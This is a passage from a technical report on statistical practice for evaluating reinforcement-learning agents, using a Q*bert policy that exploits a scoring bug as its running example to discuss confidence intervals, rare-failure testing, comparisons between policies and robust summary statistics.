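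Even an exact rate applies only to the starts used to calculate it. We can't infer from the thirty no-op starts what the policy would do after a five-second wait, or from a position that a human player had reached.

### What today's software does by default

The software an evaluator picks may settle the test conditions without the evaluator noticing. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists two ready-made versions of each game. With the wrapper from Stable-Baselines3, that makes three common set-ups for Q*bert:

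| Set-up | Frames per action | Stickiness | No-op start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE/Qbert-v5 | 4 | 0.25 | None |
| QbertNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 | None |
| QbertNoFrameskip-v4 with the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper | 4 | 0 | 1 to 30 |

In the first row, the game always begins the same way, but actions arrive late throughout. In the second, nothing varies, so a deterministic policy will get the same score every time it plays. In the third, only the start varies.

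The wrapper has two other defaults that suit training better than testing. It ends an episode whenever the agent loses a life, and it reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1. An evaluator who wants scores for whole games has to turn both off.

An evaluator should report the software version as well as the settings, because the same environment name can refer to different conditions in different versions. Under the v5 names, an action lasted five frames until February 2022, when version 0.7.4 changed it to four. The release notes for the latest version listed, 0.12.0 of May 2026, mention no change to the number of frames or the stickiness.

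Different default settings can change which algorithm performs best. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared four algorithms under the settings from the original papers and under their own defaults, which include sticky actions. The ranking stayed much the same in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the original settings, but IQN led from early on under the new ones. The two sets of settings also differed in other ways, such as when an episode ends and how often the agent acts at random, so sticky actions may not be the reason for the change.

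### The objection that noise changes the task

Sticky actions arguably create a different and harder game, because an Atari joystick doesn't ignore a quarter of the player's inputs. Hausknecht and Stone concede that any randomness from outside the game "will necessarily degrade the performance of a learning agent". The Farama Foundation also warns in its documentation that a stickiness of 0.25 can lower scores. In a game like Q*bert, where one wrong hop loses a life, an evaluator might mistake failures caused by the noise for a weakness of the policy.

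The usual reply is based on how humans play. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was the highest stickiness at which human play-testers couldn't detect any lag. *First return, then explore* adds that these games were designed for people, who can't time their actions to the exact frame. Any score a human can reach should therefore be achievable with sticky actions too. On this view, the deterministic game is the unrealistic one, because it gives the agent a precision that human players lack.

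This is a good reply, but it doesn't prove that the noise is harmless. Players may not notice a delay that still lowers their scores, and the documentation gives no scores for the play-testers. The evidence from learning algorithms is mostly reassuring. In the comparison by Machado and colleagues, DQN never lost more than 11% of its score, though Sarsa(λ) lost 19% in Space Invaders (percentages calculated for this report). *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) reports that an agent trained with sticky actions, without extra tuning, got results very similar to the deterministic ones in most cases.

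Those algorithms could adapt to the noise during training. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that training and testing should always use the same conditions, because that is closer to realistic tasks. *Go-Explore* first looked for solutions in a deterministic game and added noise later. Both approaches are defensible, but an evaluator who tests a policy under noise that was absent from training should say so, because a low score may reflect the change in conditions.

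The right conditions depend on what the evaluator wants to know. The thirty fixed starts are the better test of whether the Freiburg policy can reach the bug at all, and from which starts, because sticky actions might hide an exploit that needs exact timing. The evaluator needs sticky actions, or something like them, to test whether the exploit would still work on a console with a person at the joystick. Sticky actions make the number of possible games far too large to play them all, so the evaluator has to estimate the success rate from a sample.

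## Deciding how many runs to make and how sure the rate is

Another thirty test runs of the Freiburg policy, with new random starts, might have given 5 or 12 successes instead of 8. An evaluator who reports a success rate should therefore also say how far it may be from the rate over a very large number of runs.

### The binomial model

Suppose that every run succeeds with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one run has no effect on any other. Independent probabilities multiply, so any particular sequence of k successes and n − k failures has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Counting all the orders in which the k successes can fall gives the binomial distribution:

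P(k successes in n runs) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The share of successes, k/n, then varies around p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When a policy's true success rate is 27%, the rate measured over thirty runs has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. One evaluator could easily count 6 successes (20%) and another 10 (33%) using the same policy and test.

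Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. At a rate near 27%, an evaluator needs about 75 runs to get an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time, and about 300 runs to get one within 5.

### When the model fails

An evaluator who plays ten starts of a deterministic game three times each has thirty results, but only ten of them carry information. More generally, if m runs share each start and their outcomes have a correlation of r, then n runs are worth about

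n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. In the deterministic case r is 1, and thirty runs are worth ten. With sticky actions, r would be somewhere between zero and one.

The binomial model still fits the Freiburg runs, even though some starts probably came up more than once, because the program drew each start independently. An evaluator who plays every possible start once doesn't need the model.

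Shared random seeds are more dangerous because they are easy to overlook. If thirty parallel processes start from the same seed, they may all play the same game, and so all succeed or all fail.

Pooling different tasks also violates the statistical model's assumptions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. If the passage is hard for a language model, the model will tend to get several of the questions wrong. In their simulations of small tests with questions clustered like this, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters, unlike the ordinary formula and the standard correction for clusters, gave intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should.

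Pooling runs from different tasks usually makes the binomial interval too narrow if the tasks stand for a larger family. If the evaluator cares only about these particular tasks and runs each one equally often, the interval is too wide, because the differences in difficulty between the tasks are fixed, not random.

### An interval for eight successes in thirty

One way to build a confidence interval is to go through every possible rate p and keep those that fit the data. Edwin Wilson proposed a simple test of fit in 1927. A rate p stays in if the observed share, p̂, lies within z standard deviations of it:

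|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the Q*bert policy, p̂ is 8/30 and n is 30. The middle of the interval is (0.267 + 0.064) / 1.128 = 0.293, and each end is 1.96 × 0.0871 / 1.128 = 0.151 away from it, so the interval runs from about 14% to 44%. A policy that triggers the bug in anywhere from one to three games out of seven could have produced the published count.

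The "95%" means that if many evaluators each tested a policy and computed a Wilson interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Saying that *this* policy's rate has a 95% probability of lying in a range requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate is assumed equally likely, the range after 8 successes in 30 runs is 14% to 45%, so the distinction makes almost no practical difference here.

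A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it. It guarantees that at least 95% of intervals contain the true rate, but the intervals are wider. For 8 out of 30, it gives 12% to 46%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious for everyday use and recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

### Why the usual formula misleads

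The formula in most textbooks is simpler:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The Wald interval calculates the standard deviation from the observed share, whereas Wilson's method uses each candidate rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For 8 out of 30 runs, it gives 11% to 42%, which is a few points too low but not badly wrong.

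The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all thirty runs fail, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that success is impossible. But a policy with a true success rate of 5% will fail in all thirty runs about 21% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. For this policy, a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 79% of the time. With one, two or three successes in thirty runs, the lower end of the interval falls below zero.

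Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a tool-use test with only 20 questions. They then simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, did poorly as well. (If all the results are failures, so is every resample.)

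They accept that the usual formula works well with thousands of examples but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. There is little reason to look for such a threshold, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code in standard software.

### What a few runs miss

If an outcome has probability p in each run, the chance that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which evaluators of coding agents call pass@k.

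| True rate | 2 runs all miss it | 10 runs all miss it | 30 runs all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 5 |
| 27% (8/30) | 54% | 4.5% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% | 2,995 |

An evaluator who ran only two episodes, the number used in each round of the Freiburg learning curves, would have had a 54% chance of seeing no sign of the exploit. Ten runs would probably have been enough to find it. The table gives a 4.5% chance of missing it in ten runs, but that figure assumes a true rate of 27%, which is an estimate. If the true rate is 14%, the chance of missing it in ten runs is 22%.

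The same calculation also gives an upper limit on the success rate after n runs without a success. The highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p close to 3/n. After thirty failures, the success rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. Likewise, after thirty successes in thirty runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, unless the evaluator has tested every possible start.

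### Searching for failures too rare to sample

When a single failure could be a disaster, plain sampling soon requires too many runs to be practical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind study by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), gives the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% sure that its car has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles.

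They looked for a way to spend test runs only on starts that are likely to cause trouble. The obvious way to find such starts is to train a network on past failures, but a good agent has hardly any. They used the agent's own history instead, since its earlier versions failed much more often and, with luck, from similar starts. The method goes like this:

1. During training, record each start, how far training had got, and whether the agent failed.
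2. Train a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a given start.
3. Draw a batch of starts at random and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

They tried this on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The humanoid was reliable enough to fall only about once in 110,000 episodes. The table gives the number of episodes that each task took, with the median over five separately trained agents in the first two rows:

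| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, chosen starts | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, chosen starts | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A random tester would have needed more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent used in all its training.

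A search of this kind finds failures but doesn't give their rate, because the evaluator has deliberately picked bad starts. The last row of the table comes from a related method, importance sampling, that corrects for the choice. If the evaluator makes a certain start ten times as common as it normally is, each failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure. In general,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × c

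where c is 1 if the run from start x fails and 0 if it doesn't, and w(x) is the normal probability of drawing x divided by its probability under the evaluator's choice. The estimate is right on average even with a poor predictor, as long as every start that can cause a failure keeps some chance of selection.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be badly wrong in a single evaluation. If the predictor gives a very low chance of failure to a kind of start that is actually dangerous, most evaluations will never try that start and will report too low a rate, while a few will hit it and report a rate far too high. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method won't work if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions never did. Their main defence is that random testing with a practical number of runs would usually find no failures at all. When they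 used random testing to compare 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had still not failed by the end, so they could not tell which of those 36 was the most reliable.

### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

A different approach is to measure how close each test case comes to failing and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for language models, which may face billions of queries after release but only thousands in testing. A query that produces a harmless answer might have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one, or a one-in-fifty chance. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and the forecast depends on how it grows among the most dangerous queries:

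1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln q).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters after release, such as one query in 100,000.

As a made-up example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The line then predicts that one query in 10,000 has at least 4.6%, and one in 100,000 has at least 13%. So a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answer could still indicate a risk in a larger release.

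Jones and colleagues tested this with queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two models that Anthropic released in 2024, along with their base versions. From 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

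Ten points are few for extrapolating a line so far, and the researchers note that the forecast depends on which queries happen to be in the test. The forecast also assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, but an inventive attacker would deliberately send different ones.

In most of their experiments, they calculated the elicitation probabilities directly from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. For broader behaviours, an evaluator has to sample many answers to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. It samples from a version of the model steered toward harmful behaviour and corrects the estimate for the steering.

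Extrapolation wouldn't help with the Q*bert policy under no-op starts, because each start triggers the bug either always or never, which leaves no intermediate probabilities to fit a line to. It might work with sticky actions, which would give each start its own probability of triggering the bug.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose the first policy triggers the bug in 8 of 30 runs and a second triggers it in 15 of 30. The Wilson intervals for the two rates are 14% to 44% and 33% to 67%. These overlap, but Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that checking for overlap is a weak test that can miss real differences. To judge whether the second policy is really more reliable, it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two rates.

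Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by Newcombe that combines the two Wilson intervals. Here it gives a difference of −1 to 44 percentage points, so the data don't quite rule out that the policies are equally good. The Bayesian calculation they prefer gives a probability of about 97% that the second policy has the higher rate (both results are calculated here).

The evaluator would have done better to work out the number of runs in advance. The usual planning formula, for each policy, is

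n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For rates of 8/30 (27%) and 50%, the formula gives 65 runs of each policy. With only 30 runs of each, the power is about 48%, so the comparison would miss the difference about half the time. Telling 27% from 37% takes about 340 runs of each.

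Pairing can reduce these numbers. If both policies play from the same starts, the evaluator can ignore every start where they have the same outcome. Suppose the thirty starts come from a very large set, and the first policy succeeds from 8 of them and the second from 15. If the second succeeds from all 8 starts that work for the first, the outcomes differ on 7 starts, and all 7 favour the second policy. If the policies were equally good, a split that one-sided in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)^7, or 1.6%, so this is fairly strong evidence of a difference. But if the second policy's 15 successes all come from starts where the first fails, the split is 15 to 8, and equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven 21% of the time.

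Pairing requires care with random numbers. If one seed controls everything, creating networks of different sizes uses up different quantities of random numbers, so the environment then draws different starts for each network. Patterson and colleagues describe this problem and recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment.

An evaluator who compares several policies also has to allow for the higher chance of a false alarm. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so with five comparisons each must pass at 1% instead of 5%.

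### Stopping early

Checking results as they come in and stopping once the difference looks convincing can save time and supervision on a physical robot, but with an ordinary test it makes false alarms more likely. An evaluator who checks at five equally spaced points, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 14% chance of at least one.

A sequential test has stopping limits that make it safe to check the results after every run. Abraham Wald developed one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a robot policy succeeds 50% of the time or only 27% (8/30). The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1, then multiplies it by 0.5/0.267, or 1.875, after each success and by 0.5/0.733, or 0.682, after each failure. The evaluator stops when the ratio goes above 16 or falls below 0.21, accepting 50% in the first case and 27% in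 the second.

These limits keep the chance of wrongly accepting 50% to about 5%, and of wrongly accepting 27% to about 20%. The test ends early if the first five runs all succeed or all fail. On average, it takes roughly 12 runs if the true rate is 27% and 16 if it is 50%, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 25 (calculated here). An unlucky sequence can still take longer than the fixed-length test.

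Comparing two robot policies with unknown success rates is harder, because there are many possible pairs of rates to tell apart. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) seeks a near-optimal stopping rule for comparing policies that learn from demonstrations.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, calculate a lower bound on a robot's performance using as few runs as possible for the confidence and precision that the user chooses. They can also bound the whole distribution of a performance measure, which is useful when runs have graded results rather than just success or failure. For a plain count of successes, an evaluator can get a lower bound from a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. For example, eight successes in thirty runs support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the policy succeeds at least 14% of the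 time.

### Test runs and training runs

The success rate discussed so far describes one finished policy. Someone who wants to use the Freiburg training method will also want to know how often it produces a policy with the exploit. More test runs of the same policy can't measure this, because a new training run would produce different weights.

Patterson and colleagues compare a policy to one rat in a maze and the training method to the rat's subspecies. Timing one rat thirty times gives a good idea of how fast that rat is, but learning about the subspecies requires timing more rats. Similarly, thirty test runs of one policy show that the method can produce that policy, but provide almost no information about how often it will.

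Only one of the three five-hour training runs on Q*bert produced a policy with the exploit. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for one success in three is about 1% to 91%, so the method might find the exploit in nearly every training run or only very rarely. Even the count of one is a little uncertain, because thirty test runs without the exploit don't prove that the other two policies could never trigger it. The three policies saved after one hour don't add to the sample, since they come from the same three training runs.

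Pooling the test runs hides this uncertainty. Eight successes in 90 test runs is 9%, and a Wilson interval that treated all 90 as independent would run from 5% to 17%. That looks precise, but it describes only these three policies. For a method that produces policies of varying reliability,

variance of the average success rate = B/m + W/(m × n)

where m is the number of training runs, n is the number of test runs per policy, B is the variance of the true success rate from one policy to another, and W is the average of p(1 − p) over the policies. Raising n reduces only the second term. Suppose that the policies' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and that W is 0.07:

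| Training runs | Test runs per policy | Test runs in total | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 9.1 points |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 8.7 points |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 3.9 points |

Ten times as many test runs hardly help. Spreading the original 90 over thirty policies more than halves the error.

Repeating a training run many times takes a lot of computing. One of the Freiburg training runs used 400 processors for ten hours (the paper counts this as five hours on 800). The researchers would have needed 29 training runs, or about 116,000 processor-hours for a single game, to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that turns up in one training run out of ten. Three runs was a normal number at the time, given how much computing each one took.

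Patterson and colleagues don't accept this excuse. They write that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should do different research. They think five training runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and even thirty can be too few. In one example, they trained networks with the DQN algorithm on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, and about 5% of the runs ended in very poor performance. A set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these, which would make the algorithm look both better and more consistent than it is. They needed about 20 runs to show the true amount of variation and 30 to estimate the average well.

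They also tried to reproduce a well-known 2018 result for Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns to control simulated robots. The original paper used five training runs. They used thirty and got a lower average and a wider spread. Adding a phase of random exploration that was in the original code but not in the paper brought the average close to the published one, though the spread was still wider. They got the closest match by keeping only their best five runs. They call this bad practice and did it only to see whether it would reproduce the published curves, so it isn't evidence that the original researchers did the same.

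### The row-by-row comparison in the Freiburg paper

Chrabaszcz and colleagues mix up test runs and training runs when they compare their own strategy with OpenAI's. For each of the eight games, they ranked each strategy's three policies by average score, then compared best with best, middle with middle and worst with worst. They ran a Mann–Whitney U test on each pair's two sets of thirty scores, which checks whether scores from one set tend to be higher than scores from the other. After five hours of training, their strategy was significantly better in 9 of the 24 pairs and significantly worse in 7.

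Each of these tests compares two *policies*, so a significant result means only that the policies differ and is not evidence that the strategies do. Even two policies from the same strategy can differ significantly. The best of OpenAI's Q*bert policies scored 12,775 in all thirty runs and the next best scored 5,075 in all thirty, so the test would find the first significantly better, although the same strategy produced both.

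In the pair with the exploit, the Freiburg policy has by far the higher average, but if its 22 low scores were all below 12,775, it lost 22 of every 30 comparisons with OpenAI's best policy. The Mann–Whitney test would then favour OpenAI's policy, with a p-value of about 0.001 (arithmetic). A simple count of significant wins wouldn't show that the average and the test favour different policies.

A fair test of the strategies would treat each training run as one observation. With three runs per strategy, there are 20 ways to split the ranks of the six policies between the strategies, all equally likely if the strategies are equally good. Even if every policy from one strategy outscored every policy from the other, the two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 10%, so no result on a single game could have reached the usual 5% threshold. Reaching it would have required at least four training runs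 per strategy. On Q*bert, the Freiburg strategy has the higher average score in 8 of the 9 possible pairings, which gives a p-value of 20%.

Comparing the strategies across all eight games is more informative. Averaged over the three training runs, the Freiburg strategy scored higher in Alien, Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and OpenAI's scored higher in the other four (calculated from the published table). The paper claims only that the simple strategy is competitive with the more elaborate one. The even split is consistent with that claim, but there were too few training runs to rule out a sizeable advantage for either strategy.

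Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the same sorted rows to test whether five hours of training beat one hour, and found a significant improvement in 16 of 24 cases. Each five-hour policy came from further training of a particular one-hour policy, so the results were naturally paired. Sorting the two columns separately can match one training run's one-hour result with another's five-hour result.

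## Choosing the figure that sums up the runs

A reader may want to know whether the policy can succeed at all, how often it succeeds, or whether it is reliable enough to use. One success is enough to show that it can succeed. The success rate shows how often it does, which for the Freiburg policy is 8 runs in 30, or 27%. Whether it is reliable enough depends on how bad the failures are and how many successes in a row the user needs.

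You can't answer any of these questions directly from a mean score. The mean predicts how many points the policy would collect over a long series of games, so it is the right figure for someone who cares only about the total.

### Four averages of the same runs

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not publish the thirty individual scores, so the calculations here assume that a run scores 975,000 if it triggers the bug and 4,400 if it doesn't. These are round values that fit the reconstruction. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by thirty, and the median is the middle of the sorted list. The interquartile mean is the average of the scores that remain after removing the lowest and highest quarters. The mean of the worst tenth is the average of the lowest three scores.

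The table gives all four for the actual count of eight successes and for some other counts (all arithmetic from the two assumed values):

| Successes in 30 runs | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 231,000 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| **8** | **263,000** | **4,400** | **65,000** | **4,400** |
| 9 | 296,000 | 4,400 | 126,000 | 4,400 |
| 16 | 522,000 | 975,000 | 550,000 | 4,400 |
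| 23 | 749,000 | 975,000 | 975,000 | 4,400 |
| 28 | 910,000 | 975,000 | 975,000 | 328,000 |

The mean rises by about 32,000 with each extra success. The median stays at the level of a failed run until half the runs succeed, and the mean of the worst tenth of runs stays at that level until fewer than three runs fail. The interquartile mean changes only when the number of successes is between 7 and 23.

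The Q\*bert result falls at the edge of that range. The calculation used for the table rounds a quarter of thirty, 7.5, down to seven and drops that many runs at each end. If eight runs succeed, one success remains among the sixteen runs being averaged and raises the mean to 65,000, a score that no run came near. If only seven succeed, all of them are dropped. If the true success rate is 27%, a fresh set of thirty runs would contain seven or fewer successes about 43% of the time. Two evaluators who tested the same policy in the same way could easily report interquartile means that differ by a factor of fifteen.

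Rounding matters just as much. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) avoids it by giving some runs a fractional weight. With three runs, the middle one counts fully and the outer two count a quarter each. On the Q\*bert runs, this method keeps one success at half weight and gives about 37,000. Dropping seven runs from the bottom and eight from the top, to keep exactly fifteen, gives 4,400.

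Which policy looks better also depends on the summary figure used. By the mean, the Freiburg policy is far ahead of OpenAI's best policy, which scores a steady 12,775 points, though the size of the lead depends on the time limit. OpenAI's policy is ahead by the median or the worst tenth of runs. By the interquartile mean, the Freiburg policy is ahead if it has eight successful runs but behind if it has seven.

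### Where the interquartile mean comes from

Researchers in reinforcement learning took up the interquartile mean for a different purpose, comparing algorithms across many games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for a better way to make such comparisons. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small subsets of those runs to see what a laboratory with only a few runs would have reported.

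"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" puts every score on a common scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. A single game can dominate the mean of these scores. In one Atari benchmark, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond. The median over games can ignore poor results, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it. The median is also noisy. In the paper's simulations, it took 25 training runs per game to establish a 25% improvement and 100 to establish a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores from all runs on all games, needed far fewer runs.

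In that study, each score is an average over 100 test episodes of one trained policy. The Freiburg policy would enter the calculation as a single number, 263,242, and the split between its eight good runs and twenty-two bad ones would be lost before any trimming. Averaging this way is reasonable for ranking algorithms, but it can't show whether a particular policy is reliable.

The method has since become common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, teaches it as a robust alternative to the mean and the median. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it for five training runs on each of 26 Atari games, because a few games, such as Breakout and Boxing, are so easy for agents that the scores would inflate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also says that unusually high scores make the mean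 overstate an agent's typical performance.

### When the outliers are the finding

In Q\*bert, the unusually high scores are the important result because they reveal the exploit. An average designed to resist them would show the exploit only weakly or not at all.

Patterson and colleagues make the same objection about rare failures. They saw the DQN algorithm fail rarely but catastrophically in nearly every environment they tried. In a simple navigation task called Cliff World, some of its agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal. Trimming those agents would hide a real shortcoming of the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues also suspect that some researchers choose the interquartile mean because it lets them use fewer runs, but they accept it for collections of environments, where trivial and impossible games would otherwise distort the comparison.

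*SUN* (2026), which presents a method for getting agents to seek out novelty, uses its own results to defend trimming. One version of the method ranks second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median, because it collapses in some training runs on the two hardest mazes. A weaker but steadier rival ranks higher by the median. The paper's argument for the interquartile mean is that it describes typical performance without letting either extreme decide the ranking.

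That description is fair, but someone who plans to train an agent only once on a hard maze has good reason to care about the collapses. Even a comparison of algorithms should therefore report the interquartile mean alongside a figure that includes the bad runs.

The case for trimming is much weaker for repeated runs of one policy. Games in a benchmark have different scoring systems, so an extreme value may reflect the game more than the agent. Thirty runs of one policy on one game share a scoring system, and each is an outcome a user could get. A faulty scorer can still produce a false extreme, as in Asterix, but the remedy is to correct that score and keep the run.

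Evaluators can also trim results unintentionally. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. The shorter limits cut off the worst episodes before they could affect the average much, so the algorithm looked better and steadier than it was.

### Measuring the spread and the bad runs

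Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate figures for reliability, including two for repeated runs of a finished policy. The first is the interquartile range, which is the distance between the score a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the score three quarters of the way up. The second is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance:

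CVaR(α) = the average score among the worst share α of runs

The mean of the worst tenth in the table above is CVaR(0.1).

Chan and colleagues applied these measures to five algorithms for controlling simulated bodies. They trained each algorithm 30 times on each task and then ran every finished policy 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but their finished policies did relatively poorly on both reliability measures. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN matched or beat it on many of the reliability measures. Chan and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to inspect reliability separately from typical performance.

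The interquartile range works well for scores that spread out smoothly, but when scores fall into two separate groups, it changes as abruptly as the interquartile mean. For seven, eight and nine successes in thirty runs, it would be 0, about 728,000 and about 971,000 (using the usual interpolation between neighbouring scores). A reader could take the zero to mean that the policy is perfectly consistent, though it triggers the bug in almost a quarter of its games. Another common measure, the median distance from the median, is zero even with eight successes, because 22 of the 30 runs score exactly the median. Chan and colleagues avoid that measure because it suits lopsided distributions less well.

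They also divide the spread by the policy's median score, so that policies with different score levels are comparable. For the Q\*bert policy, the median is the score of a failed run, and the result would be about 165. If the failed runs scored twice as much, the result would halve, although the policy would trigger the bug no more reliably.

The mean of the worst tenth of runs doesn't have this problem. It is the score a user can expect when a run goes badly, which for this policy is a few thousand points. But which runs count as bad depends on the purpose. A game developer who wants agents to play by the rules would count the eight high scores as failures and look at the top tenth instead.

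Both measures are still in use. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated runs of policies that defend computer networks, because the interquartile range leaves out the extremes, including the worst outcomes. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, combines spread and risk into a single reliability score. This makes ranking easier, but readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a wide spread or from a few very bad runs.

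### Showing all the scores

When outcomes fall into two groups, the safest summary is a plot of every outcome. Thirty dots on an axis would be enough for Q\*bert, preferably on a logarithmic scale so that the low scores don't merge.

*Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) ran its best agent on each Atari game from 100 random seeds and plotted every score. On Gravitar, 10% of the runs scored 2,000 points or more, which beat the best published methods of the time. An interquartile mean would have dropped all of those runs. Clary and colleagues, whose Q\*bert agents' scores fell into two clusters, argue for reporting a trained agent's performance as a distribution instead of a single number.

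Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, which is more compact and makes it easier to compare several policies. For every threshold τ, it plots

share above τ = (number of runs that score more than τ) / (number of runs)

With the assumed scores, the curve for the Q\*bert policy starts at 100%, drops to 27% at 4,400 points, stays flat until 975,000, and then falls to zero. The height of the flat part is the success rate, and its two ends are the typical scores of failed and successful runs. The choice of success threshold doesn't matter within the flat part, because any threshold there counts the same eight runs as successful.

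The curve also gives the median, which is the threshold where it crosses 50%, and the mean, which is the area under it. Changing one run moves the curve by at most one thirtieth at any threshold, whereas one extra success multiplied the interquartile mean by fifteen.

The curve for OpenAI's policy stays at 100% up to 12,775 points and then drops to zero. It crosses the Freiburg policy's curve, so neither policy is better at every threshold. OpenAI's is the better choice for someone who needs 10,000 points, but someone who needs 100,000 can only use the Freiburg policy.

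Agarwal and colleagues draw one profile for all of an algorithm's games and training runs, which can mislead. A flat part at 27% might come from policies that succeed erratically on every game, or from policies that always succeed on 27% of the games and always fail on the rest. To judge reliability, an evaluator has to draw a separate profile for each policy on each game.

### pass@k and pass^k

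Many tasks have only success or failure as a result, not a score. Evaluators of language models often summarise repeated attempts at such tasks with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

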